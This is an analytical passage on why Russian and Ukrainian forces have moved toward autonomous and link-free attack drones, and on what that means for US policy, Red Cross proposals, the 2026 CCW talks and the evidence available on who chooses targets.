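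Jamming made the existing radio link unreliable, but it didn't determine what would replace it. These months are a useful test of whether jamming forced the shift, because nothing suggests that it eased that spring. Ukrainian crews still dropped the software when it performed badly, and Russian crews adopted a different solution because it performed well.

The cable limits a drone's range and payload. The Institute for the Study of War reports that its reach grew from about 7 km in early spring 2025 to about 20 km that summer. But a longer cable weighs more, and Beskrestnov said that the longer-range drones carried warheads of only about 1.5 to 3 kg. That is enough to disable a car and injure the people in it. In November 2026, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* (Safronov, 2026) reported that 100 km reels were on sale in Russia, but their sale doesn't show that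 a drone can pull out that much cable in combat.

The price of cable has become another limit. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50 km spool, which used to cost around $300, now costs around $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350. Both sides import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers. The Fourth Law's guidance modules cost roughly $70 each, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, so one long spool costs as much as about 35 modules. This difference would give armies a reason to prefer software even if jamming had not changed since 2024.

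### What share of drones uses each method

Published figures on the use of fibre-optic drones conflict. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) put their share in April 2026 at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, but the Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine relies on them far less than Russia does. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that they made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard was using by September, up from about a fifth. The National Guard may be unusual, so its figure can't be extended to the army. The safest conclusion is that the use of fibre-optic drones has grown a great deal since 2024 and that nobody has published a reliable share for either side.

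Figures for onboard guidance are even scarcer. In 2024, about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine contracted had AI functions of any kind. Since then, the public record has consisted mostly of individual orders. Rozouvan (2026), in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, reports that delivery of 50,000 drones with onboard autonomy began in July 2026. That order amounts to only a few per cent of the several million drones Ukraine makes in a year. No dated figure gives the share of all drones in use that can steer themselves into a target, let alone the share that can select one.

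### A satellite link that the supplier can cut

A satellite terminal can keep a pilot in contact with a drone far beyond the reach of the cables now in combat use. Rubicon began flying Molniyas with Starlink terminals in early November 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). In January 2026 the drones attacked vehicles on the E-50, a highway that carries supplies to the Donetsk front. The Institute says these attacks reached up to 100 km behind the front, while Rubicon claimed distances of 26 km to just over 70 km. A larger drone, the BM-35, reached Kyiv with a Starlink terminal on 26 January. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that drones with these terminals resisted jamming and that their pilots could control them in real time over long distances.

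SpaceX, which runs Starlink, ended this within days. At Ukraine's request, it restricted terminals in the country on 1 February, and by 5 February Fedorov had said that Russian terminals no longer worked there. Babel, citing The Atlantic, reports that SpaceX wrote the software for a list of approved users in about a day, and that a source called the block a political decision by the company's head, Elon Musk.

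The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* quotes a Ukrainian government communications centre's claim that Russian assaults had been suspended. The Institute for the Study of War cited more modest evidence, that a Ukrainian brigade in the south had reported fewer assaults and FPV flights and that Rubicon had stopped giving the locations of its strikes. Russian forces kept using mesh networks, in which drones pass signals from one to the next. A Ukrainian commander expected them to need about six months to find a substitute for Starlink.

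In October 2026 Ukraine had a similar problem with Starshield, the military version of the service. Militarnyi reported that connections began to drop when drones exceeded a speed that ranged from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the unit and the type of drone. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* adds that troops had to cancel combat missions. The threshold soon rose to 160 km/h, and in mid-November two soldiers told Cook (2026) that this limit was still in place (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*).

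The cause of the limit is disputed. Militarnyi says SpaceX acted at the White House's request. President Zelensky said SpaceX had denied that there were any restrictions and blamed a technical fault, an explanation he did not believe. Whatever the cause, a Hornet diving at its top speed of 200 km/h would exceed the limit and might then have to finish its attack without a pilot, even if nobody was jamming it.

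The Russian case suggests that losing a supplier can also push an army towards autonomy. Russia lost Starlink in February 2026, and Ukrainian officials say it began testing autonomous Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia in May. A decision by an American company may therefore have contributed as much as Ukrainian jamming to the development of a Molniya with no link. No published evidence confirms this, and Russia was already working on such drones, since V2Us without modems had appeared in September 2025. But the Molniya, a cheap aircraft, gained a satellite link, lost it and then appeared without any link within about eight months.

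Crews have other ways to keep a human pilot in control. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, reports growing use of uncrewed motherships, which carry FPVs closer to their targets, alongside a constant contest over frequencies. According to the Institute for the Study of War, relay drones had already helped extend the Molniya's average range to as much as 50 km by summer 2025. Like Starlink, these methods give the pilot more range and some protection from jamming.

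### Pilots, numbers and distance

Ukraine would have reasons to want autonomy even if Russia had no jammers. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that front-line units often had only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and some as little as 30%. According to CSIS, Ukraine wants AI-driven drones to reduce soldiers' direct involvement in fighting and make attacks more effective. Terminal guidance can help a less experienced pilot hit a target, but each drone still needs its own pilot to fly it to the point where it can lock on, so the technology does little to reduce the number of pilots an army needs.

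Flying many more drones with the same number of pilots requires software that needs much less supervision. According to Euromaidan Press, a person struggles to operate more than five drones at once, whereas AI might control hundreds. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces by a factor of 100, though the newspaper found no prospect of mass deployment soon. The need to save pilots is a stronger motive than jamming for letting software select targets. If ten drones reach an area together, one person may not have time to check ten pictures and approve ten strikes, even with good links.

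Attacks on pilots provide another motive. RUSI reports that Rubicon's units hunt Ukrainian drone operators. According to Forces News, RUSI analyst Justin Bronk linked a rise in operator deaths one summer to Russian attacks on their hiding places. Terminal guidance gives pilots only limited protection, because they still have to fly most of the mission from within radio range. A cable removes the radio signal that might reveal a pilot's position, but the pilot must stay within the cable's length of the drone. A satellite link lets the pilot work from much further back, and a crew using a drone with no link can leave as soon as they have launched it.

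Distance and cost are often joint reasons for autonomy. The Kyiv Independent names flights beyond radio contact as one of the most obvious uses for it, especially on drones too cheap to justify a Starlink terminal. It also says there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, since they spend so long over Russian cities. Distance therefore explains onboard navigation well but onboard target selection poorly.

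A test in western Ukraine shows how an army might extend an attack while people still choose the target. People picked a parked car, and an American V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed it from several angles. The V-BAT passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone called the D4, whose software only had to find and recognise the same car. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent the drone off course for some 20 minutes, but it recovered without help from its operators.

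Signal loss at low altitude is a simpler reason for terminal guidance. Trees and hills would cut links near the target even with no jammer within 50 km.

### Where the jamming explanation fits

Jamming alone makes it necessary for a drone to select its own target only under fairly narrow conditions. The link has to fail before a person can see the target. The target also has to be mobile, or its position unknown, because otherwise a planner could give the drone coordinates or a picture before launch. And the crew must have no cable, relay or satellite link that would get through. If any of these conditions is missing, a person can still choose the target despite the jamming.

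Jamming can also encourage the use of target recognition indirectly. If it forces a drone to replace satellite navigation with a less accurate method, the drone may need recognition software to hit even a fixed object, such as a tank at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station.

Jamming explains what armies have mostly fielded better than it explains what they may field next. McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September, in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, that both sides have used semi-autonomous drones in combat, but that fully autonomous ones do not yet dominate the battlefield.

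Jamming best explains the terminal guidance on Ukrainian FPVs, because crews asked for help when jammers and other defences were stopping their attacks. It explains the V2U's visual navigation nearly as well. It explains the removal of the V2U's modem less well, because the phone network was already hard to jam. The designers may have worried more about Ukrainian mobile operators blocking the SIM cards, or decided that the software no longer needed outside help.

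Jamming partly explains the Hornet and the Zaporizhzhia strike. It is a good reason for a Hornet to navigate by camera, but the drone's ability to recognise trucks also lets a crew launch several at once. Jamming is only one of several plausible reasons for building a Molniya with no link, along with radio silence and the risk to pilots.

Jamming explains the other cases poorly. The unit near Chasiv Yar could still fly camera drones over the area after its test, and the bases in the airfield raid were not prepared to jam mobile phones. Jamming explains Libya least well, because the jamming the UN Panel described came from the side that had the Kargu-2s.

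## What the cases mean for rules on human control

Rules on autonomous weapons usually try to keep a person in charge of the use of force. A person can set limits before launch, or approve or stop an attack while it happens. When jamming cuts the link, or the drone has no radio, only the limits set before launch apply. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the standards for judging these cases come from national policies, proposals and the general law of war.

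### The American directive and the lost link

The United States has the most detailed national policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department rewrote the directive in 2023 and kept that phrase, but neither version defines "appropriate". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence official described the policy as keeping a human operator "in the loop". The 2023 text does not contain those words, and it allows the military to field fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approve them.

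The 2012 version of the directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft to make sure that, with "degraded or lost communications", the weapons did not attack targets that no authorised operator had selected. The fallback that X-Drone's founder described for his quadcopters would have broken this requirement. The directive still allowed such a weapon if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

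The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has no equivalent sentence. Jamming appears only in the definition of "failure", listed as a cause along with others such as spoofing, decoys and "communications degradation". Designers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but under the definition this does not mean removing risk "by never engaging targets". A drone therefore doesn't have to break off an attack just because it has lost its link.

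The deletion probably changed less than it seems to. Under the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if it has no intended autonomous mode, so a drone with a deliberate fallback like X-Drone's needs the review anyway. The change matters for accidental failures, because designers in 2012 had to prevent a jammed drone from choosing a new target, whereas now they have to make such a failure acceptably unlikely.

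Paul Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the old text limited only how long an attack could last, while the new one also limits where it can take place. He concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". A weapon that can't stay within its limits must end the attack or get more input from an operator, and since a jammed drone can't get that input, it would have to end the attack. Scharre also points out that the testing requirement is softer. Tests once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they do.

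The policy may soon change again. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the directive but keeping its basic definitions.

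The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Outsiders know little about how the Pentagon uses it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the review.

### Ukraine's rule and Russia's position

Ukraine's rule is stricter than the American one, but its exact meaning is less clear. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception. Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, describes the rule as a ban on any use of AI in those stages. His description cannot be literally true, because such a ban would outlaw the terminal guidance that the ministry has certified for FPVs.

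UNITED24 Media's version is more plausible, but it leaves unclear when a person must verify the target. A drone that loses its link after the pilot locks on complies if the check before the lock is enough, but breaks the rule if a person has to verify the target during the last stage. Ukrainian units evidently follow the looser reading, since terminal guidance is meant to finish an attack when nobody can verify the target any more. UNITED24 Media also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the ban may be an internal ministry rule rather than a law.

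Russia opposes new rules. At the CCW Review Conference in November 2026, it argued that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies, according to the legal news service Jurist. It also cited a 2024 paper in which it said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. This position commits Russia to applying existing law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, to every V2U and Molniya it launches, but not to having a person approve each strike.

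### The Red Cross's limits, applied to the cases

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, set out a more specific proposal in 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For all others it proposes limits:

- on the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks
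- on the duration, area and scale of an attack
- on the situation, for example to places without civilians
- on the design, so that a person can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time

Together, this proposal and the American directive offer a way to compare the drones, although neither binds Ukraine or Russia. The American definitions are especially useful because they distinguish a particular object from a type of object. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group but a model of tank is not, so a drone set to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous.

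| Drone and use | Under the 2023 US definitions | Under the Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| FPV whose pilot locks it on to a truck | Semi-autonomous | Not covered, because a person selected the truck |
| Quadcopters sent to hunt near Chasiv Yar | Autonomous | Banned if they targeted people |
| V2U told to attack the first warehouse it sees | Autonomous | Outside the suggested limit on target types |
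| Molniya sent to the Zaporizhzhia petrol station | Semi-autonomous if the fuel tanks there count as one selected group, otherwise autonomous | If autonomous, outside the limits on target types, civilians and supervision |
| Hornet hunting military trucks without an operator's approval | Autonomous | Permissible only with limits on area and time, no civilians nearby and working supervision |

The warehouse row uses Serhii Beskrestnov's general example of how crews instruct such drones, and it is unclear whether anyone gave a V2U that order. The Hornet row is also hypothetical, since operators usually approve its targets. The Molniya row shows a weakness in the American definitions. Whether the drone counts as autonomous depends on how the planner thought about a few fuel tanks, even though the danger to people near the tanks is the same either way.

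### What Ukraine is testing and discussing

Practice in Ukraine has already gone beyond the ministry's rule at least once, if Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the test near Chasiv Yar is right. Ukraine's reported tests of self-targeting systems in Crimea would breach the rule unless a person verified each target or the ministry exempts tests.

The rule may change, as the government has reportedly discussed loosening it with defence companies. In October 2026 NPR reported that President Zelensky had warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. NPR presents this as a warning, not a policy, and does not specify in its summary which decisions he meant or which army would hand them over. Still, the warning and the talks together suggest that the Ukrainian leadership doesn't expect the present limits to last long.

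### The case that human control is eroding

Mako argues that practice could change faster than the rules. Armies write rules for a piece of hardware, buy it and maintain it for years, but a software update a week after delivery can greatly expand what a drone does. Commanders may then come to see removing the human as a practical necessity, without waiting for approval from above. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes similar pressure between states, noting that some American defence leaders have said the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

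Russia's V2U and Molniya drones fit this argument best. Both later appeared in versions that nobody could call off. Russia announced neither change, and the public learned of both from wreckage.

The Ukrainian evidence is more mixed. Kokhanovskyy said that restrictions had prevented wider use after the test near Chasiv Yar, which counts in the rule's favour. Ukrainian pilots still choose the target in nearly every attack described in detail. Someone who believes control is eroding could answer that the rule has so far held back a technology that rarely worked well, and that pressure to relax the rule will be much greater once the technology does work well.

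Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that having a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators face constant pressure to defer to a faster machine. If he is right, human control can weaken even when the operator's link to the drone works and a person approves every strike.

His claim seems too sweeping for the attack at Borysivka, where the crew checked the building against a map before locking on. It is more persuasive when a tired pilot has a few seconds to accept one of the objects the software has outlined. A rule that only requires approval treats both cases alike. Evidence on how often pilots reject the software's suggestions would help test the claim, but neither army has published any.

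### Control exercised before launch

Human control may also have moved to an earlier stage. People chose the petrol station at Zaporizhzhia, and planners prepared the routes for the airfield raid, so people had decided much of each attack before any drone took off.

A commander who sends a drone to a fenced airfield for five minutes to attack bombers exercises more control than one who sends it to a town for an hour to attack vehicles, even if neither can watch. The American limits on time and area rest on this idea, as do most of the Red Cross's proposals.

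But decisions made before launch go out of date. The quadcopters near Chasiv Yar reportedly flew for about ten minutes before they began to search. In that time a car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 8 km, further than the drones flew. A commander who had seen an empty area at launch could not know it was still empty when the search began. Terminal guidance has the same problem on a much smaller scale, because the pilot's information is only seconds old when the drone takes over.

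The size of the area matters at least as much. A square 5 km across contains 25 times as much ground as one 1 km across, and the commander has to be right about all of it. Beyond some size, choosing the area is no longer a decision about any particular attack. Neither the directive nor the Red Cross's proposal specifies that size, and a single figure would hardly suit both an empty field and a city.

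Zaporizhzhia also shows that a person can have extensive early control and still use it badly. If the person in control wanted to attack the station, a rule that only requires human control would not have protected the people killed there.

### Older weapons that strike without a link

For decades, armies have used weapons that finish an attack without a control link. A soldier who fires a heat-seeking missile usually can't call it back. The 2023 directive classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected target. Terminal guidance on an FPV fits this description well. So does a drone that lost its signal during the airfield raid and flew on to a bomber planners had already picked.

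The comparison with fire-and-forget missiles is harder to extend to drones that search for targets. Such a missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, but nobody selected targets for the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar. The radar-hunting Harpy is a better precedent, but it attacks air-defence radars, which civilians do not operate. A camera drone that looks for trucks has a harder task because civilians also drive trucks, store propane and walk along roads, so the Harpy's record can't justify using one.

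Landmines are another precedent for weapons that strike without anyone choosing the victim. The American directive excludes them. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines since 1997, largely because a soldier or a child can set one off, so the precedent does not make new weapons of this kind acceptable.

A missile's cost limits how many an army fires and gives it a reason to choose targets carefully. Guidance modules for FPV drones are cheap enough to buy in very large numbers. Even if each drone does only what a missile could already do, there would be many more attacks that nobody can stop.

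The cases support different readings. The comparison with older missiles is right for terminal guidance, the only form of onboard targeting known to be in wide use. The airfield raid and the Zaporizhzhia strike are better described as cases in which people made their decisions earlier. The V2Us without modems and the test near Chasiv Yar are the best evidence that control is eroding, though it is still unclear what those V2Us selected for themselves.

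### Telling soldiers from civilians

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and their property. How well a searching drone does this depends on its software and on where people send it. Suppose the software recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military trucks. The table shows what the drone would attack among 1,000 vehicles on each of two imaginary roads.

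| Road | Military trucks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the vehicles are military | 450 of 500 | 5 of 500 | About 1% |
| One vehicle in 100 is military | 9 of 10 | About 10 of 990 | About 52% |

The software is equally accurate on both roads, but on the second it attacks more civilians than soldiers. This is a strong argument for limits on area, and it shows that a manufacturer's accuracy figure is a poor measure of the danger to civilians. It also means an army can't safely move a drone that did well on an empty front line to a highway behind it.

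A weapon that can recognise objects may harm fewer civilians than one that can't. The United States argued in the CCW talks in 2018 that automated target recognition could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. If a bus arrives after launch, a drone with a camera could in principle recognise it and turn away, while a shell would still land where the gunners aimed it.

To get this benefit, developers have to program the drone not to carry out some attacks. This is technically possible, since CSIS describes Ukrainian software that can label civilian cars and minivans. But no published account of the six cases describes a drone that broke off an attack because it recognised civilians.

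The argument also depends on what the autonomous drone replaces. If jamming has made piloted drones useless and the alternative is unguided artillery, a drone that searches a small area for tanks may well be safer for nearby civilians. If it replaces an FPV drone whose pilot can still see the target area, it removes the person who would have noticed a civilian bus. In Ukraine, autonomous drones will often replace piloted ones that still work, since fibre-optic and satellite links let pilots operate under jamming.

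### Surrender and calling off an attack

The ban on attacking soldiers who are surrendering poses a further problem for software. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones by gesturing to the camera, which was possible because a person was watching. A drone without a link to its operator would recognise the gesture only if its developers had trained it to do so. Raised hands are only one sign of surrender, so the software would have to recognise others too.

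Drones that attack only vehicles avoid part of this problem, although a vehicle's crew can still surrender. That partial benefit is one practical reason to limit autonomous attacks to equipment, as the Red Cross proposes. Under the American directive, supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships can skip the senior review only if they target equipment and not people.

A rule could require drones to break off an attack whenever they lose contact with their operators. This would preserve the ability to abort, since an operator could call off the attack while in contact and losing contact would also end it. But defenders could then stop attacks by jamming the link. Armies adopted terminal guidance to prevent this, so they are very unlikely to accept such a rule.

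A more realistic rule would let a jammed drone finish an attack on a target that a person had already approved, but require it to return, land or crash safely if nobody had approved one. The 2012 American directive contained the core of this idea. The rule would allow nearly all the terminal guidance that crews have described and forbid the fallback that X-Drone's founder described. It would not cover drones that never had a link, so states would need a separate limit for those.

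### Who answers for a mistake

Mako warns that when software selects the target, it becomes less clear whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state is accountable. He adds that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which would make violations easier to deny.

In the Zaporizhzhia case, missing footage is less of an obstacle to assigning responsibility than it might seem, because someone ordered the attack on the petrol station. Investigators would need to identify that person and establish what he knew, as they would after an artillery strike, but would not need to decide whether the software was to blame.

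Responsibility is harder to assign when the order was lawful and the software misidentified the target. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack military trucks and it hits an ambulance. A conviction for a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and the commander may have had neither. He could still be at fault if he knew that the drone often confused the two vehicles, or if he sent it somewhere full of ambulances. The state would remain responsible under international law, but perhaps no individual would be.

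Testing and record-keeping could narrow this gap. The 2023 directive calls for realistic tests against an enemy's countermeasures, and for new tests when the software or the surroundings change. A commander who had to read the results before using the drone could no longer claim not to know its error rate. Front-line units in Ukraine would find this procedure hard to follow because they change software as faults appear.

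### Geneva, November 2026

States tried to agree on a path to binding rules at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which was due to last five days and ended early on Saturday, 21 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International and clearly sympathises with the states that wanted a treaty.

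Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. By Thursday evening the key parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. The supporters then made a series of concessions. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", but at about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

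According to Løvold, Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold holds the United States jointly responsible for weakening the text, but attributes the objection to "negotiate" only to Russia.

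Jurist reports that the mandate runs through 2027 and 2028. States will decide only at the end whether the result becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

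The Swiss have a point, because states had discussed the subject since 2013 without agreeing to draft any instrument. But the states that opposed the word "negotiate" can also block whatever the drafting produces. The timetable is also slow compared with the pace of this war, since Zelensky's warning concerned 2027, the first year of the new talks.

The United States and China reached a vaguer understanding that same month. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account said more broadly that AI should stay "always under human control". Without a text, nobody can tell whether a person who chooses a search area and launches a drone is "involved" enough, which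 is the point on which these cases differ.

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, writing treaties without waiting for consensus. Neither Russia nor the United States joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could set a standard and put pressure on suppliers, but would not bind Russia unless Russia joined.

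## What each kind of evidence can prove

A rule that a person must choose the target works only if someone can find out afterwards whether a person did. The choice can be a single button press, several kilometres from the explosion, that leaves no trace outside the crew's own equipment. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that autonomy may be only a setting on a drone that a pilot otherwise flies remotely. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, whose makers need centrifuges that inspectors can look for, whereas hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. A drone without a link to its operator may not even leave video or a log of commands.

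Evidence may show what a drone could do, how it operated in a particular strike, or who chose the target. On the last question, Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by AWS* that the range of possible targets narrows in stages, so even an autonomous weapon never does all the selecting. An investigator therefore has to establish how far people had narrowed the choice before the software took over. At Zaporizhzhia, people had apparently narrowed it to a few objects at one petrol station.

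The table gives the most that each kind of evidence can usually establish by itself.

| Evidence | What the drone could do | How it operated in the strike | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video released by the attacker | Tracking, if the display shows it | Whether the video link worked, up to the last frame | Seldom |
| Intercepted video | The functions visible on the display | Yes, for the part intercepted | Yes, if a person confirms the target on screen |
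| Wreckage | What the hardware allows | Only that nobody steered it, if it had no receiver or cable | No |
| Recovered code | What the software includes | Only with the settings or a flight log | Only with the same records |
| Radio monitoring | Little | Whether the drone was transmitting | No |
| Makers and soldiers | Yes, though makers have something to sell | Yes, from the crew that flew it | Yes, from the crew that flew it |
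| Intelligence publications | Yes, if they show the parts or code | Rarely | Rarely |
| UN panel reports | Yes, if they disclose their evidence | Only if they document a particular strike | Only if they document a particular strike |

### Video

Units choose which strike videos to release and where to cut them, so the red squares in the Hornet clips don't show whether the operator or the drone picked the truck. Kallenborn suggests looking instead for behaviour, specifically reactions faster than a human's. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, also suggests looking for swarms that split into more groups than any plausible number of operators could control.

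Neither clue helps much with the six cases. A single drone diving on a single truck doesn't need superhuman reactions. Numbers can also mislead. Kallenborn notes that a crew can send many drones along a preset route, which may have happened at Velykyi Burluk. Distance from the front doesn't help much either, because a drone far from its crew may still have a pilot watching. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes camera footage from long-range Russian attack drones over a city and the mesh networks they use to strike Kyiv precisely.

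Intercepted video is more useful because it can include the pilot's menus, and the side that flew the drone doesn't edit it. In the Ukrainian FPV footage that a Russian channel published, the display waits for a person to confirm the target. Such video can confirm that a person was in control, but it can't reveal a drone that searches for targets without transmitting, because there is no signal to intercept.

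### Wreckage, code and radio signals

A missing hardware component often proves more about a drone than one that is present. Kallenborn argues that a drone without a specialised AI chip almost certainly lacks autonomous capabilities, whereas a drone with one may still have a person in the loop. But the Harpy hunts radars autonomously without needing such a chip, so a missing chip is evidence against autonomy only in drones that search by camera.

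Kallenborn also counts the lack of any means of receiving commands as strong evidence of autonomous operation. It is strong evidence that a drone steers itself but, as with the V2Us without modems, not that it chooses its own target. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* is suitably cautious about a Molniya with no visible control antenna, concluding that the design "suggests a move toward greater autonomy".

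Code can show which objects a drone's developers trained its software to attack. But crews and manufacturers change software often, so a copy from one wreck may not match what another drone was running. Code also doesn't record which functions the drone used, as in the Zaporizhzhia case. A flight log could show this if it recorded what the camera detected, what the software locked on to and whether any command arrived. Kallenborn writes that investigators can recover data from drones, including flight logs, images and video, but he warns that military models may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Nobody has published such a log from any of the six cases.

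Radio monitoring can establish that a drone was sending no radio signal, as with the group over Zaporizhzhia, though investigators also have to rule out control through a fibre-optic cable. If monitors pick up a signal, they learn only that a pilot could have been in control. The early V2Us, for example, had working modems, but it is still unclear how much their crews used them.

An intercepted order would be much better evidence of who chose the target, and Kallenborn mentions signals intelligence about orders or plans as a possible source. A recording of a commander telling a crew to hunt anything in a given area would almost settle the question, but intelligence services seldom release such recordings because doing so would reveal what they can intercept.

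### Witnesses, intelligence services and the UN

Usually only the crew knows firsthand who chose the target. The two soldiers at Borysivka are good witnesses to their own decision. Alexander Kokhanovskyy is a much weaker source on the test near Chasiv Yar because he did not attend it.

Intelligence services can take captured drones apart, so their evidence is strongest on what a drone can do. Ukraine's GUR dismantled the V2U but published no record of a particular attack. Russian engineers also dismantled a damaged Bumblebee. The New York Times saw two Russian technical intelligence reports on that drone. One praised its electronics, noted the faults of a prototype and predicted that the technology would prove effective. Because the engineers were apparently writing for their own armed forces rather than the public, their praise of an enemy weapon deserves more weight than a press release.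 They may still have exaggerated the threat to get their superiors' attention.

A UN panel has investigators and rules on corroboration, and it doesn't sell weapons, but readers can't assess the evidence it keeps secret. Whether a drone was remotely piloted or autonomous also hardly mattered to the Libya Panel's task of tracing arms shipments.

### What the sources stand to gain

Makers gain from describing their drones as highly autonomous to buyers and safely controlled to everyone else. STM did both with the Kargu-2.

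Governments have a similar incentive to say that the enemy's drones kill without human control and that their own obey a person. Ukraine also wants its allies to stop the flow of components to Russia. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that GUR published its V2U findings on a platform called War & Sanctions and named two Russian and two Chinese firms involved in making the drone. GUR warned in the same statement that foreign suppliers help Russia get around sanctions. The list of parts is no less reliable for this, since chip and camera manufacturers can check it, but they cannot check the claim about target selection, which served the same campaign.

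Some officials are mainly addressing their own side. General Vladyslav Klochkov, who wrote that a new Shahed "decides" by itself, ended his post by complaining about Ukraine's slow procurement. Tom's Hardware quotes him: "We are fighting inertia." Describing an alarming Russian drone supported his complaint. Armies can also gain from a reputation for unjammable drones, because an enemy who believes it may waste effort looking for new defences.

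Serhii Beskrestnov is harder to assess as a source. Much of the public record on the V2U and the Molniya comes from him, and he is also an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister. That role gives him access to wreckage few others see, but also a reason to stress the danger. His photographs are better evidence than his remarks because other specialists can examine them.

Statements that cause trouble for the speaker's own side are more persuasive. Shortly after losing his post as defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov told Kramer that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system, despite his former ministry's rule. But he had promoted autonomous drones for years, so the admission was not wholly against his interests.

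### One report, many entries

The New York Times published its account of the Zaporizhzhia strike on 24 August 2026, and Semafor and Meduza summarised it that day. Kun.uz's *Toʻliq sunʼiy intellekt boshqaruvidagi Rossiya droni Ukrainada 3 nafar tinch aholini oʻldirgan* (2026) carried it in Uzbek the next day. These reports, in several languages, all rest on one investigation.

Databases built from press reports are another kind of evidence. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes one run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of stories on AI. Language models identify which clusters describe an incident, then write a title, a summary and a list of harms from three of the articles, chosen by how their outlets rank in their countries. The OECD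 states that it does not independently verify the information.

The models classify what an article states, not the evidence behind it. As a result, the OECD entries on Chasiv Yar and the V2U present Kokhanovskyy's second-hand account and Beskrestnov's one sentence about a market as fact.

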